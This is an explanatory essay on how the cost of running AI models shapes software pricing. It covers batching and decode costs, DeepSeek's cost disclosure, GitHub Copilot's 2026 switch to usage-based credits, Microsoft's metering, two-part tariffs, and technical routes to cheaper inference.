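# How the cost of running AI models changes software markets and the spread of AI

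## Why copying software costs almost nothing and running a model does not

Running a trained AI model to produce an answer is called inference, or serving. Its cost is separate from that of training, the long computation in which a company builds the model. Each time somebody asks a chatbot a question, a specialised computer in a data centre works on the reply for some seconds, and someone pays for that time. Ordinary software has almost no such cost, since a company that has written a spreadsheet program can deliver a copy to its millionth customer for a fraction of a cent. That company can sensibly offer free versions, flat monthly subscriptions and large packages of programs at one price. These offers make less obvious sense for a seller who pays for every use, and the difference affects what AI will cost, how many companies will sell it and who will be able to use it.

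### Fixed, marginal and average cost

A fixed cost, such as the cost of writing a program or training a model, stays the same however much the seller supplies. Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more unit, such as a copy, a user or an answer. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units.

Suppose a company spends $10 million writing a program and 10 cents delivering each copy. If it sells 100,000 copies, the average cost is $100.10. If it sells ten million, the average cost is $1.10. The marginal cost is 10 cents in both cases. A company that charged its marginal cost would never recover the $10 million, so software companies set prices by what customers will pay. Varian (1997) drew that conclusion in *Versioning Information Goods* for all goods with large fixed costs and small reproduction costs.

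Software is very profitable once it sells because each copy costs little to supply. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product. A $50 copy that costs 10 cents to deliver has a gross margin of 99.8 per cent. Software companies also pay for servers and customer support, which lowers the margin, but those costs are small compared with the price.

### How software companies price copies that cost nothing

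The business handbook *Information Rules* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) starts from the observation that information is "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce" and sets out the pricing methods that follow from it.

Free tiers, versions of a service offered without charge, are the simplest case. A free user costs the seller almost nothing, so the only real risk is that someone who would have paid uses the free version instead. In return, the seller gains a user who may pay later or bring in others.

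Selling several versions at different prices takes more care. In notes to accompany the book, Shapiro and Varian imagine an emailed newsletter with 100 impatient readers who would pay $20 for it and 1,000 patient readers who would pay $6. The best single price is $6, which brings in $6,600. If the seller instead charges $20 for a Wednesday edition and $5 for a late edition on Friday, which both groups value at $5, the impatient readers spend $2,000 and the patient readers $5,000, for a total of $7,000. The seller makes the late edition worse on purpose, so that patient readers will buy it and impatient readers will not.

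Real software companies did the same. Varian describes a student edition of the mathematics program Mathematica that ran slowly because its maker had switched off its use of part of the computer's processor. The student edition sold for a little over $100, and the professional edition for more than $500. Microsoft sold Windows NT Workstation for about $260 and the server edition for $730 to $1,080, and an analysis by O'Reilly Software found that the two were essentially the same program.

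This depends on the copies being free. If each newsletter cost $5.50 to deliver, the seller would lose 50 cents on every sale of the Friday edition. The seller would do best to charge $20 and drop the thousand patient readers.

Bundling, the sale of many products for one price, can bring in more money than selling them separately because it is easier to predict what customers will pay for the whole set than for each product. In *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) consider 20 digital goods, each of which a customer is equally likely to value at any amount from nothing to a dollar, independently of the others. If the goods are sold separately, the best price is 50 cents each. Half the customers buy any given good, and the seller takes in an average of $5 per customer. Most customers value the whole set at close to $10, because their high and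 low values average out. At a price of $8, about 94 per cent of them would buy it, and the seller would take in roughly $7.50 per customer.

A subscription is also a bundle, but it combines a customer's uses of a program over time. A customer may want the program badly in March and hardly at all in April, and the annual fee averages the two. In the 1990s, some observers expected software to be sold by use instead. Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, wrote in 1997 that once the internet could handle tiny payments, "we'll rent tiny bits of software for seconds at a time." Bakos and Brynjolfsson argued that low payment and delivery costs make it easier to sell by the piece, while low production costs favour bundling.

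Bundling becomes less attractive once each item costs something to supply. Let each item cost *c*, with customers' valuations again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best price for an item sold alone is (1 + *c*)/2, which earns (1 − *c*)²/4 per potential customer. Nearly every customer values a very large bundle at about ½ per item, so the seller earns about ½ − *c* on each. When *c* is zero, the bundle earns twice as much, 0.50 against 0.25. The two are equal at *c* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and above that the bundle earns less. Bakos and Brynjolfsson give this threshold in *Bundling Information Goods* and add that for a bundle of only two items, a cost of 0.14 is enough. The threshold can be far lower. If 99 per cent of customers have no use for any given item, a cost of about 0.4 per cent of the highest valuation is enough to make bundling the worse choice, because the seller pays to supply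 many items that the buyer doesn't want.

An AI subscription is not quite that bad a case, since the provider pays only for the answers that customers request. But a flat fee makes each further answer free to the customer, who has no reason to avoid requests that are worth less than they cost to serve. Customers also differ enormously in how much they ask. Bakos and Brynjolfsson identify high marginal cost and large differences among customers as the conditions under which a single price for everything works badly.

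### What happens when a model answers a request

Models read and write text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, points out that tokens fit the usual picture of a digital good poorly. Nobody can store or resell them, the cost of making them depends on chips, memory and energy, and a provider can make only a limited number at any moment.

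Running a model costs more than copying software because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, from its memory and do arithmetic with them to produce any output. A request goes through two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the user's text, processing all the tokens in parallel. One pass over the parameters serves thousands of tokens, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

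Then comes generation, or decode. The model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and for every new token the chip has to go through the parameters again. There is little arithmetic to do on each pass and a great deal of fetching. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put the use of a graphics chip's arithmetic units during this stage in single-digit percentages. (Their paper makes the case for a rival chip design, but that generation is limited by memory is common ground among engineers.)

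Batching is what makes this affordable. If a hundred people are waiting for answers from the same model, the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them to work out the next token for all hundred. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written at the research institute Epoch AI, reduces the simplest case to one line. The chip time needed for one output token is the larger of two quantities:

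chip-seconds per token = max( *W* / (*b* × *M*), *A* / *C* )

Here *W* is the size of the parameters in bytes, *M* is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second, *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *A* is the number of operations needed per token (about two per parameter), and *C* is the number of operations the chip can do per second.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can read 3.3 trillion bytes from memory and do 2,000 trillion simple operations each second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, must read all of them to produce a token. This takes the chip 21 milliseconds, so a lone user gets at most 47 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $11.80. With 100 users served in one batch, the same 21 milliseconds yield 100 tokens, and the cost falls to 12 cents. It stops falling at about 4 cents, with about 300 users,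 because the arithmetic then takes as long as reading the parameters.

These are ideal figures, and a real service does worse. In Erdil's fuller calculation, which includes the time chips spend communicating with one another, an efficient set-up for a model of this size costs 27 cents per million tokens, using seven chips and a batch of 136 requests.

The gain from batching has limits because each conversation needs its own working memory, a store of intermediate results called the key-value cache, and the chip has to read that store too. The cache grows with the length of the text. *SnowballCost* (2026) therefore splits the measured cost of a generated token into a part that the whole batch shares and a part that each user adds. The per-user part hardly matters for answers of a few dozen tokens. For answers of a thousand tokens or more, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*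 (2026), dividing by the batch size understates the cost.

Speed is the other limit, because a bigger batch makes everyone in it wait longer. Yuan and Long give figures for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model released in 2025, on a server with eight H100s. With 16 users, each receiving 17 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about $21. With a hundred users, the cost falls to $9.41, but each user receives only six tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. Spreading the model over a much larger cluster cuts the cost much further, which is one basis for the argument that scale favours big providers.

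A slow service costs less to supply than a fast one. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) contrasts this with the software versions Varian described, where the seller had to make a good product worse to offer a cheaper one. A model provider that charges more for quick answers is charging for machine capacity it could otherwise have shared among more people.

### Why output costs more than input, and cached text least of all

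All the tokens in a prompt share one pass over the model's parameters. An output token can share its pass only with other users' requests, and providers never have as many of those as they would like. This explains the price difference found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which reports that providers typically charge more for the tokens a model generates than for those in the prompt.

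Caching widens the range of token prices. Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed, such as a chatbot's standing instructions, a long contract about which a lawyer asks ten questions, or the earlier turns of a conversation. The provider can store the results of that processing and load them instead of repeating the work. According to Demirer and colleagues, providers usually discount these reused tokens more than anything else they sell. Demirer and colleagues place reasoning tokens, which some models generate while working towards an answer, at the other end of their ranking. Customers pay for reasoning tokens even though they may never read them.

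*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) lists the public price of Google's Gemini Pro in September 2026, for prompts above 200,000 tokens, as $4.00 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $18.00 per million output tokens. At those rates, a question about 250,000 tokens of documents, with a 2,000-token answer, costs about $1.04. If 240,000 of the document tokens are already cached, the cost falls to about 17 cents, excluding any storage charge. The caching discount matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, because an agent usually sends the whole history of the task to the model at each step.

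### The cost of a token

For a provider, all of this comes down to three numbers: what the machine costs per hour, how many tokens it can produce per second when full, and its utilisation, the share of that capacity which is doing paid work. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so

cost per token = hourly machine cost / (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

If a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 15,000 tokens a second, it makes 54 million tokens an hour at full utilisation, at a cost of $0.37 per million. At 50 per cent utilisation it makes 27 million, and the cost is $0.74 per million. At 25 per cent it is $1.48. The cost per token rises because the hourly bill stays the same while the server produces fewer tokens.

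*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measures the effect in practice. Patil rented two H100s for $13.96 an hour, loaded them with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download), and sent requests at different rates, each asking for 256 tokens. At one request a second the tokens cost $15.25 per million, more than the price of some of the best commercial models. At 25 requests a second they cost $0.87 per million. The machine could produce roughly 4,500 tokens a second, but at the lower rate it was producing only about 256. Patil complains that most public calculators that compare the cost of running a model with the price of buying access leave out utilisation or ask the user to guess it, which makes running one's own model look cheaper than it is.

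Providers seldom publish their costs. The best-known exception is DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, which released figures for a 24-hour period on 27 and 28 February 2025. Its models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3 per cent of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This took an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

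Dividing the day's cost by the output gives 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading all the prompts. According to the accounts, a server handled 73,700 tokens a second when reading, including cached ones, and produced 14,800 a second when writing. At $16 per server per hour, reading cost about 6 cents per million tokens and writing about 30 cents. Multiplying these figures by the day's volumes gives $87,100, almost exactly the published total. In this working service, decode (writing) therefore cost about five times as much per token as prefill (reading).

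DeepSeek added that if it had charged its R1 price for every token, the day would have brought in $562,027, for a profit of 545 per cent on cost. That equals a gross margin of about 85 per cent, a level people associate with ordinary software, but DeepSeek actually earned less. According to *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a page on the disclosure by the hardware-rental company Atlas Cloud, much of the traffic went to a cheaper model, night-time users got a discount, and people using the website and the app paid nothing. The $87,072 cost included those free users' tokens but not training, research or salaries.

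These figures are now out of date. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), which put the cost of running DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 system at $0.156 per million output tokens. That is about half the 30 cents of early 2025, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters and each user receives 50 tokens a second instead of 20 to 22. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure comes from a benchmark on a busy machine, while DeepSeek's comes from a real day that included quiet hours. By the formula, a provider that kept the GB300 only half full would pay 31 cents. A chip's tokens per second also depends on its software. On another Nvidia system, the B200, Shan and colleagues recorded a gain of about 1.7 times in six weeks from better software alone.

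### One more answer on an idle machine, and one more machine

The formula gives an average over the hour. What one more answer costs depends on whether there is a free machine to produce it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides the hourly cost of a chip into depreciation (the purchase price spread over the chip's working life), electricity and maintenance. Yuan and Long's eight-chip server costs $350,000, or about $20 an hour over two years of continuous running, and uses about $1 of electricity an hour. Once someone has bought the server, the $20 is spent whether or not anyone sends it a request, so an extra answer at a quiet moment adds at most a little electricity. Economists call this the short-run marginal cost, the cost of one more unit with the existing equipment. With those proportions, the $20 server of the earlier example would have a short-run marginal cost of about 2 cents per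 million tokens, which is close enough to zero for the old software methods to work.

When the machines are full, serving one more user at the same speed requires another server, so the full $21 an hour counts toward the cost. This is the long-run marginal cost, the cost of one more unit when the seller has to expand to supply it. The formula gives this cost, which can be twenty or more times the short-run marginal cost. A provider that always charges the short-run cost will never recover what it spent on its machines, but if it charges the long-run cost when machines are idle, such as at three in the morning, it will turn away customers it could have served for almost nothing.

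DeepSeek's accounts show that it used up to 278 servers at the daytime peak and fewer at night, when it moved machines to research and training. It also charged less at night. But when researchers are waiting for a machine, using it to serve one more customer displaces research, which is a cost even if the electricity is trivial. A company short of chips therefore faces something close to the long-run cost day and night.

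Much of the disagreement about AI prices arises because some people are thinking of an idle machine and others of a full one. Three disputes depend on the cost of running a model. The first is whether companies will charge for software by use, as utilities charge for electricity, or whether cheaper computing will let them return to flat prices. The second is whether the savings from keeping machines full will concentrate the market in a few large companies, or whether charges for every use will make it less concentrated by pushing customers towards models they can download and run themselves. The third is who will be able to afford AI when somebody has to pay for each answer, and who will pay for those who cannot.

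## The case that software becomes a metered service

Some analysts and sellers think the cost of each answer will end the flat monthly subscription, at least for the most demanding work. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026), a note for heads of corporate IT, calls unlimited advanced AI at one price per user an "increasingly unstable economic promise".

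### How a few heavy users break a flat fee

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for $20 a month. Nine in ten users ask occasional questions and cost $4 a month each to serve. The tenth runs agents for hours and costs $120. The average cost is 0.9 × $4 + 0.1 × $120 = $15.60, which leaves $4.40 per subscriber for other expenses. If heavy users become two in ten, the average cost rises to $27.20 and the company loses $7.20 per subscriber, although each machine costs no more to run than before. The plan loses money once heavy users exceed about 14 per cent of subscribers.

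The company could raise the fee to $27.20, but light users would then pay nearly seven times what they cost, and some would cancel. If the company has 100 subscribers, 80 of them light users, and 20 light users leave, the remaining 80 subscribers cost an average of $33 each. If the fee goes up to $33 and another 20 light users leave, the average cost rises to $42.67. Each increase drives away light users whose fees were helping to pay for the heavy users, until only heavy users remain, at $120 each. Insurers call this adverse selection. The process stops early if light users value the service at much more than they pay, and it goes faster if a rival offers them the same service by the meter for $8.

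A cap on use can make the flat fee profitable again. If two users in ten are heavy users and the company cuts them off once they have cost it $40, the average cost per user is $11.20, below the $20 price. But some of the people it cuts off would have paid for more.

### GitHub Copilot changes its tariff

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers when it changed its pricing model in June 2026.

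The old pricing was not completely flat. Subscribers received a monthly number of "premium requests", and the stronger models used them up faster. But a request could count the same however long it ran, so a quick question and several hours of unattended programming could cost the user the same amount while costing the seller very different amounts. If one agent step costs 17 cents, like the mostly cached Gemini Pro request described earlier, a hundred steps cost $17, more than a month of Copilot's cheapest paid plan, Pro, which was $10.

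On 20 April 2026, GitHub stopped accepting new customers for its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, though not its free plan, and tightened usage limits for existing subscribers (GitHub, 2026). It said that a handful of requests now often cost it more than a subscriber's monthly fee. GitHub explained that a session limit kept the service from overloading at busy times, while a recently introduced weekly limit, aimed at long jobs running in parallel, capped the total tokens one person could use in seven days. It also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 plan and offered refunds to subscribers who wanted to leave.

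The pressure extended beyond GitHub. At the same time, there was brief public confusion over whether Anthropic would charge $100 a month for Claude Code, its coding agent. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that "for the moment, they won't" (*Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, 2026).

GitHub announced usage-based pricing for Copilot on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*), a week after closing sign-ups. From 1 June, every plan would include a monthly allowance of credits worth one cent each, and each request would use credits according to its input, output and cached tokens, at the model's published rates. GitHub said that it had been absorbing much of the rising cost of long sessions and could no longer do so. It argued that charging by usage would also reduce the need to restrict heavy users.

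Subscription prices stayed the same. In the April version, each plan's credits equalled its fee, so the $10 plan included $10 of credits and the $39 plan included $39. Many subscribers doubted that this would last a month. In May, GitHub added extra credits, called a "flex allotment", to the individual plans and introduced a $100 plan called Max. GitHub can change the size of the flex allotment as models and their prices change, but the credits that match the fee are permanent.

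| Plan, from 1 June 2026 | Monthly fee | Included use | Included use per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $15 | $1.50 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 | $1.79 |
| Max | $100 | $200 | $2.00 |
| Business (per user) | $19 | $19 ($30 from June to August) | $1.00 |
| Enterprise (per user) | $39 | $39 ($70 from June to August) | $1.00 |

The higher business allowances were a temporary offer to existing customers. Companies can also pool their credits, so one employee's unused allowance covers another's extra use that month, and they can set a budget for each user.

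Copilot's paid plans still include unlimited code completions, in which the model finishes the line a programmer is typing, and unlimited suggestions for the next edit. These are short pieces of text and presumably cost little to produce. But GitHub removed a feature that had made the old plans feel like a flat rate. Subscribers who ran out of premium requests could previously carry on with a cheaper model at no extra charge, but now they have to buy more credits or stop using the metered features. Automated code review now uses up both credits and paid minutes on GitHub's ordinary computing service.

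A Pro subscriber pays $10 a month, which covers up to $15 of credits. One who uses $50 of credits in a month pays $45, if he has authorised the extra spending. The allowance covers about 87 of the 17-cent agent steps described above, which an agent working on a large program could use up in an afternoon.

This fits what subscribers reported. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026), published the day after the change, described users who had spent a month's allowance in less than a day and others whose earlier use would have cost thousands of dollars at the new rates. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* collected similar complaints. These reports come from people angry enough to post on forums, who are likely to be the heaviest users. The largest sums are estimates from GitHub's preview tool, not bills anyone paid, and they apply the new rates to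 work people did when more of it cost them nothing extra.

Some users began to choose models more carefully, avoid reopening long conversations or try to get the same work from cheap models such as DeepSeek's, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot reported that many were reconsidering how often to use AI at all. Supporters of metering would say that prices are supposed to have this effect, because users were dropping requests that were worth less to them than they cost. It isn't clear from the reports how much of the abandoned work fit that description and how much was useful work that people could no longer afford.

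Subscribers who had paid for a year in advance kept the old request system until their plans ran out, but with higher multipliers, so each use of a strong model counted as more requests against their allowance. Notebookcheck reported allowances running out up to four times faster and called the change a stealth update. GitHub had said in its April announcement that the multipliers would rise on 1 June, but in a paragraph about annual plans that customers could easily have missed.

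GitHub kept Copilot sign-ups closed when metering began. In mid-June, its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced that they would reopen gradually over the following weeks, with the option to pay for extra use without moving to a higher plan. Business customers paying by card or PayPal had to wait until 1 September, and GitHub then required payment for each new seat before its user could start. With metering, unlike a flat fee, a customer can run up a large bill and then fail to pay it. In June, GitHub had already reserved the right to limit an individual's extra credits based on billing history and whether it had verified the account.

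The best evidence on what happened next comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in late October 2026 that credit use by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled. Developers evidently did not abandon the product. But the figure counts credits, including those that came free with a plan, so it doesn't measure how much more anyone paid. In July and August, existing business customers also had an allowance 58 to 79 per cent above the normal one.

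### Microsoft and the AI companies put a meter behind the seat

Programmers are unusual customers, and their agents use unusually large amounts of computing power. The argument for metering is stronger if ordinary office software is also priced by usage.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Excel and other Microsoft office programs. Microsoft set 1 December 2026 as the date from which new Business licences bought through its Cloud Solution Provider reseller programme would come with usage-based billing switched on. Previously the customer or reseller had to set this up. Existing licences are unaffected. According to Frontier, the default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, so a company with 100 users could use up to 400,000 credits a month unless an administrator changed the limit. The company pays only for what it uses.

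The fixed fee still covers what Microsoft calls everyday AI, such as summarising a document or drafting an email. The meter applies to advanced work, meaning long-running agents, specialised models and a product called Copilot Cowork. Microsoft plans to meter more services over time, and a customer's spending rules will apply to them automatically unless an administrator turns that setting off. Nadella said on the October call that the number of Copilot customers actively using credits had grown by more than 75 per cent in the quarter, though Millward's report gives no starting number.

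The AI companies have gone further with their largest customers. Frontier reports that Anthropic's Enterprise seat fee covers only access and that the company bills all use of Claude separately, at the rates it charges software developers. OpenAI offers some ChatGPT Enterprise customers a similar arrangement.

A company that earns most of its money from firms with purchasing departments may find it easier to charge by usage than one that depends on millions of people paying $20 a month. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, collects public estimates of where AI companies' revenue came from. Anthropic earned 70 to 75 per cent of its revenue from businesses and developers in May 2025, and only 10 to 15 per cent from consumers. OpenAI earned about 75 per cent from consumers in October 2024. These figures are old, and some of the business revenue came from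 per-seat subscriptions rather than token usage.

### The theory of a fee plus a meter

Economists long ago studied the same problem with bridges, railways and electricity. If each user pays the marginal cost, people use the service exactly when it is worth more to them than it costs to provide, but the owner never recovers the fixed cost. Harold Hotelling argued in 1938 that governments should charge marginal cost and cover the loss from general taxation, so that an uncrowded bridge would be free to cross.

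Ronald Coase objected in *The Marginal Cost Controversy* (1946) that covering a bridge's fixed cost from taxes would make people who never used it pay for those who did, and that nobody would know whether users valued the bridge enough to justify building it. He preferred a two-part tariff, with a fixed fee to cover the fixed cost and a charge for each unit equal to its marginal cost.

If the company selling the $20 assistant has to recover $6 per subscriber each month for staff and training, then under Coase's tariff a light user pays $6 + $4 = $10 and a heavy user pays $126. The company breaks even whether heavy users are one in ten or five in ten, and light users pay half what they paid before. But the fee excludes anyone who values their use at less than $6 above its cost. Because the marginal cost depends on how busy the machines are, usage would be cheaper at night under a strict version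 of the tariff, as it was at DeepSeek in 2025.

Under Copilot's new tariff, GitHub returns the whole $10 fee as credits, so the fee works more like a minimum purchase than like the access charge in Coase's two-part tariff. Any contribution to fixed costs has to come from the margin on the tokens, or from credits that subscribers pay for and never use. *GitHub Ends the Era of Subsidized AI Coding for All Customers* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, describes the tariff as access plus consumption.

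Bergemann and colleagues consider which allowances a seller should offer when it can't see how much each customer wants. In their model, a buyer has many tasks, gives each one a weight *w*, and gains less and less from spending more tokens on the same task. All of the buyer's weights collapse into a single number,

θ = ( ∫ *w*ᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) d*i* )^(1−σ)

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the gains from extra tokens run out. Two buyers with the same θ want the same total number of tokens, even if one spends them all on programming and the other divides them among translation, search and email. The seller can therefore treat its customers as if they differed only in θ. Its most profitable offer is a menu in which each plan has a price and a budget of credits, and the buyer spends the credits on any kind of token at what that token costs to make.

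Suppose θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among buyers, tokens cost $1 per million to produce, and *x* million tokens are worth 40 × θ × √(*x*/20) dollars to a buyer. Under their formulas, the buyer who values tokens most, with θ = 1, gets 20 million tokens for $30, or $1.50 per million. A buyer with θ = 0.75 gets 5 million for $12.50, or $2.50 per million, and buyers with θ below 0.5 get nothing.

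The middle buyer would pay the production cost of about 11 million tokens but receives fewer than half that many. The seller holds the allowance down because a more generous middle plan would draw the keenest buyers away from the $30 one. So a cap on a cheap plan is weak evidence that the seller can't afford to supply more. Copilot's individual plans follow the same pattern, with included use rising from $1.50 per dollar on Pro to $2.00 on Max.

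The result assumes that there is a single seller and that a buyer's overall demand doesn't help predict which tasks the buyer cares about most. The second assumption looks doubtful for AI, because the heaviest users are disproportionately programmers running agents. If it is wrong, a seller may do better by pricing tasks differently, as GitHub does by leaving code completions free and charging for agents.

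McDougall and Sankaralingam consider how much each buyer minds waiting, which the seller also can't see. If the seller offers a fast service at a high price and a slow one at a low price, impatient buyers identify themselves by choosing the fast one. Using latency figures for eight-chip clusters of the Nvidia H100 and the newer B200, they calculated that offering two speeds earned 26 to 66 per cent more profit than offering the best single speed. The gain appears when the cost of machine time is large relative to the value of a request. When requests are very valuable, all buyers prefer the faster chip and one tier is enough. The calculations use no sales data, but Amazon's cloud service and Anthropic have both begun to charge extra for speed.

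In their model, the best price per task doesn't fall as the customer buys more, because ten times as many tasks take ten times as much machine time. The menu above, by contrast, offers quantity discounts. GitHub combines the two approaches, with more use per dollar in its larger plans and the published rate for any use beyond the allowance.

### Who pays when a task runs long

Customers cannot predict exactly what an agent's job will cost. SAMexpert, a software-licensing consultancy, warns Copilot customers that the same prompt can use a different number of tokens each time.

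Suppose a customer gives an agent 100 tasks a month. Ninety cost the seller $1 each and ten run long and cost $30 each, for a total of $390. The agent completes 70 tasks successfully. The seller could charge $400 a month for the seat, sell credits at cost plus 10 per cent, or charge $6 for each successful task. The table shows what the buyer pays under each option, with the seller's profit or loss in brackets.

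| Price | Ordinary month | Twice as many long tasks | Only 50 tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 per seat | $400 (+$10) | $400 (−$280) | $400 (+$10) |
| Credits, cost plus 10% | $429 (+$39) | $748 (+$68) | $429 (+$39) |
| $6 per completed task | $420 (+$30) | $420 (−$260) | $300 (−$90) |

With a seat price, the seller bears the whole cost of long tasks and will want to cap them or steer the customer to a cheaper model. With credits, the buyer pays for long tasks, including those that fail. The seller then earns more when tasks run long, which is an uncomfortable incentive for a company that also decides how the agent works. Nadella said that metered spending is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver", but credits measure computing, so an agent that spends an hour making no progress uses as many credits as one that spends the hour fixing the fault.

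How much a seller can exploit this depends partly on the settings it chooses. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning before each answer. The user can accept the default, change it or leave. A user who chooses for himself adds reasoning tokens until the next one is worth no more than its price plus the cost of waiting for it, which gives

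*r* = (1/*b*) × ln( *vAb* / (*p* + *w*) )

Here *v* is the value of a correct answer, *A* is the most that reasoning can add to the chance of getting one, *b* is how quickly further reasoning stops adding to that chance, *p* is the token price and *w* is the cost of waiting per token. If users don't mind changing the setting, the default makes no difference. If they prefer to leave it alone, they will accept any default within a range around their own best choice, and the provider can pick the one that suits it best. That may not be the longest, because longer answers also take up more time on its machines.

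When software is priced per completed task, the buyer doesn't pay for failed attempts and the seller has a reason to finish the work cheaply. In 2023 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, began charging 99 cents for each customer enquiry that its Fin agent resolved. This pricing has its own selection problem, because customers with the hardest enquiries gain the most from it, and the seller has to charge everyone enough to cover them or turn some away. Both sides also have to agree on what counts as a completed task. An enquiry that the customer doesn't reopen is fairly easy to count, but a programmer and a software company might disagree about whether an agent had finished improving a piece of code.

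## The case that cheaper computing brings flat prices back

People who expect flat prices to return can accept that GitHub and Microsoft had good reason to start metering use in 2026, but they think that reason is temporary. They argue that sellers meter use while each unit is expensive and stop once a unit is so cheap that metering it costs more than it brings in.

Metering usage is expensive. Majid, who managed a large telephone-billing project, writes in *Too cheap to meter* that the company has to collect usage records, store them, price them, send invoices, chase late payers and answer complaints. France Telecom spent almost half a billion dollars on a new billing system before abandoning it. Levinson and Odlyzko (2008), in *Too Expensive to Meter*, also consider the time and mental effort that customers spend on charges. Nick Szabo's *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* argues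 that when a company bills for tiny amounts, customers can't check a full list of charges, but a short summary hides mistakes and doesn't show them which habits cost money.

Token counts are also a poor measure of cost. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) compared the chip time that four models used with the charges under several billing methods. Chip time per charged unit differed about threefold between the models when every token counted the same, and nearly fourfold at catalogue prices. Giving each model its own rate removed about a quarter of the excess. Recording how full the machine was removed 96 per cent, but customers can't see or predict how full a machine will be.

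The charges for using a model can be tiny. In November 2026, GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a question of 1,000 tokens with a 500-token answer costs 0.035 cents. Someone who asks 30 such questions a day runs up a bill of about 32 cents a month, which is less than OpenAI would spend handling one customer support email about it.

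### Where the savings come from

The flat-price case needs costs to keep falling, and they have several separate reasons to fall.

Better chips are the most obvious source of cheaper computing. A chip that fetches a model's parameters twice as fast needs half the time for each token, though this lowers the cost only if the chip rents for less than twice as much. Du, whose data on token prices run from 2020 to March 2026, finds that chips explain almost none of the fall in prices. Nearly all of the fall is a residual that the measured inputs can't account for, which Du attributes to better software and model design. But Du's data are prices, so sellers accepting thinner margins would also add to the residual. The SemiAnalysis benchmarks described earlier, in which a much larger DeepSeek model cost about half as much to run as its predecessor, combine new chips with new software, so they don't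 show how much each contributed.

Lower-precision arithmetic, or quantisation, means storing each parameter in fewer bits. In the earlier example, an H100 took 21 milliseconds to read a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. At half a byte it takes 10.5 milliseconds, and with 100 users in the batch the cost falls from 12 cents per million tokens to 6. Rounding the parameters can make the model less accurate, which limits how few bits a provider can use.

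Model design can save more. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, which Du counts as an 18-fold reduction in computation. The total cost falls by less, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory.

*AdaMTP* (2026) lists distillation and quantisation as ways to make each step cheaper. In distillation, a company trains a small model on the output of a large one. If the small model can do the job, the customer saves the difference in price. Anthropic, for example, charges 80 times as much per token for Claude Fable 5.2 as for its small model, Haiku 5.5.

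Speculative decoding attacks the slowest part of the work, the separate pass over the parameters for every output token. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first mistake and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each drafted token with probability *p*, and the draft is *k* tokens long, one pass yields on average

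1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵏ tokens.

If the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each, the large model produces 3.4 tokens per pass on average instead of one. The real gain is smaller, since the draft model takes time to run and the computation spent on rejected tokens is wasted. *AdaMTP* describes the method as lossless, meaning the customer gets the same quality of answer as from the large model alone.

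Caching can save an agent's user several times what they end up paying. On the day in June 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Willison (2026) ran up a bill of about $83, mostly on one long programming session. His agents reread 57.6 million tokens from the cache that day, and without the cache discount the bill would have been $517 higher. The provider can reuse stored work only if the new request begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so OpenAI's agent software adds new messages only at the end of the history and always lists the agent's tools in the same order (*How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, 2026).

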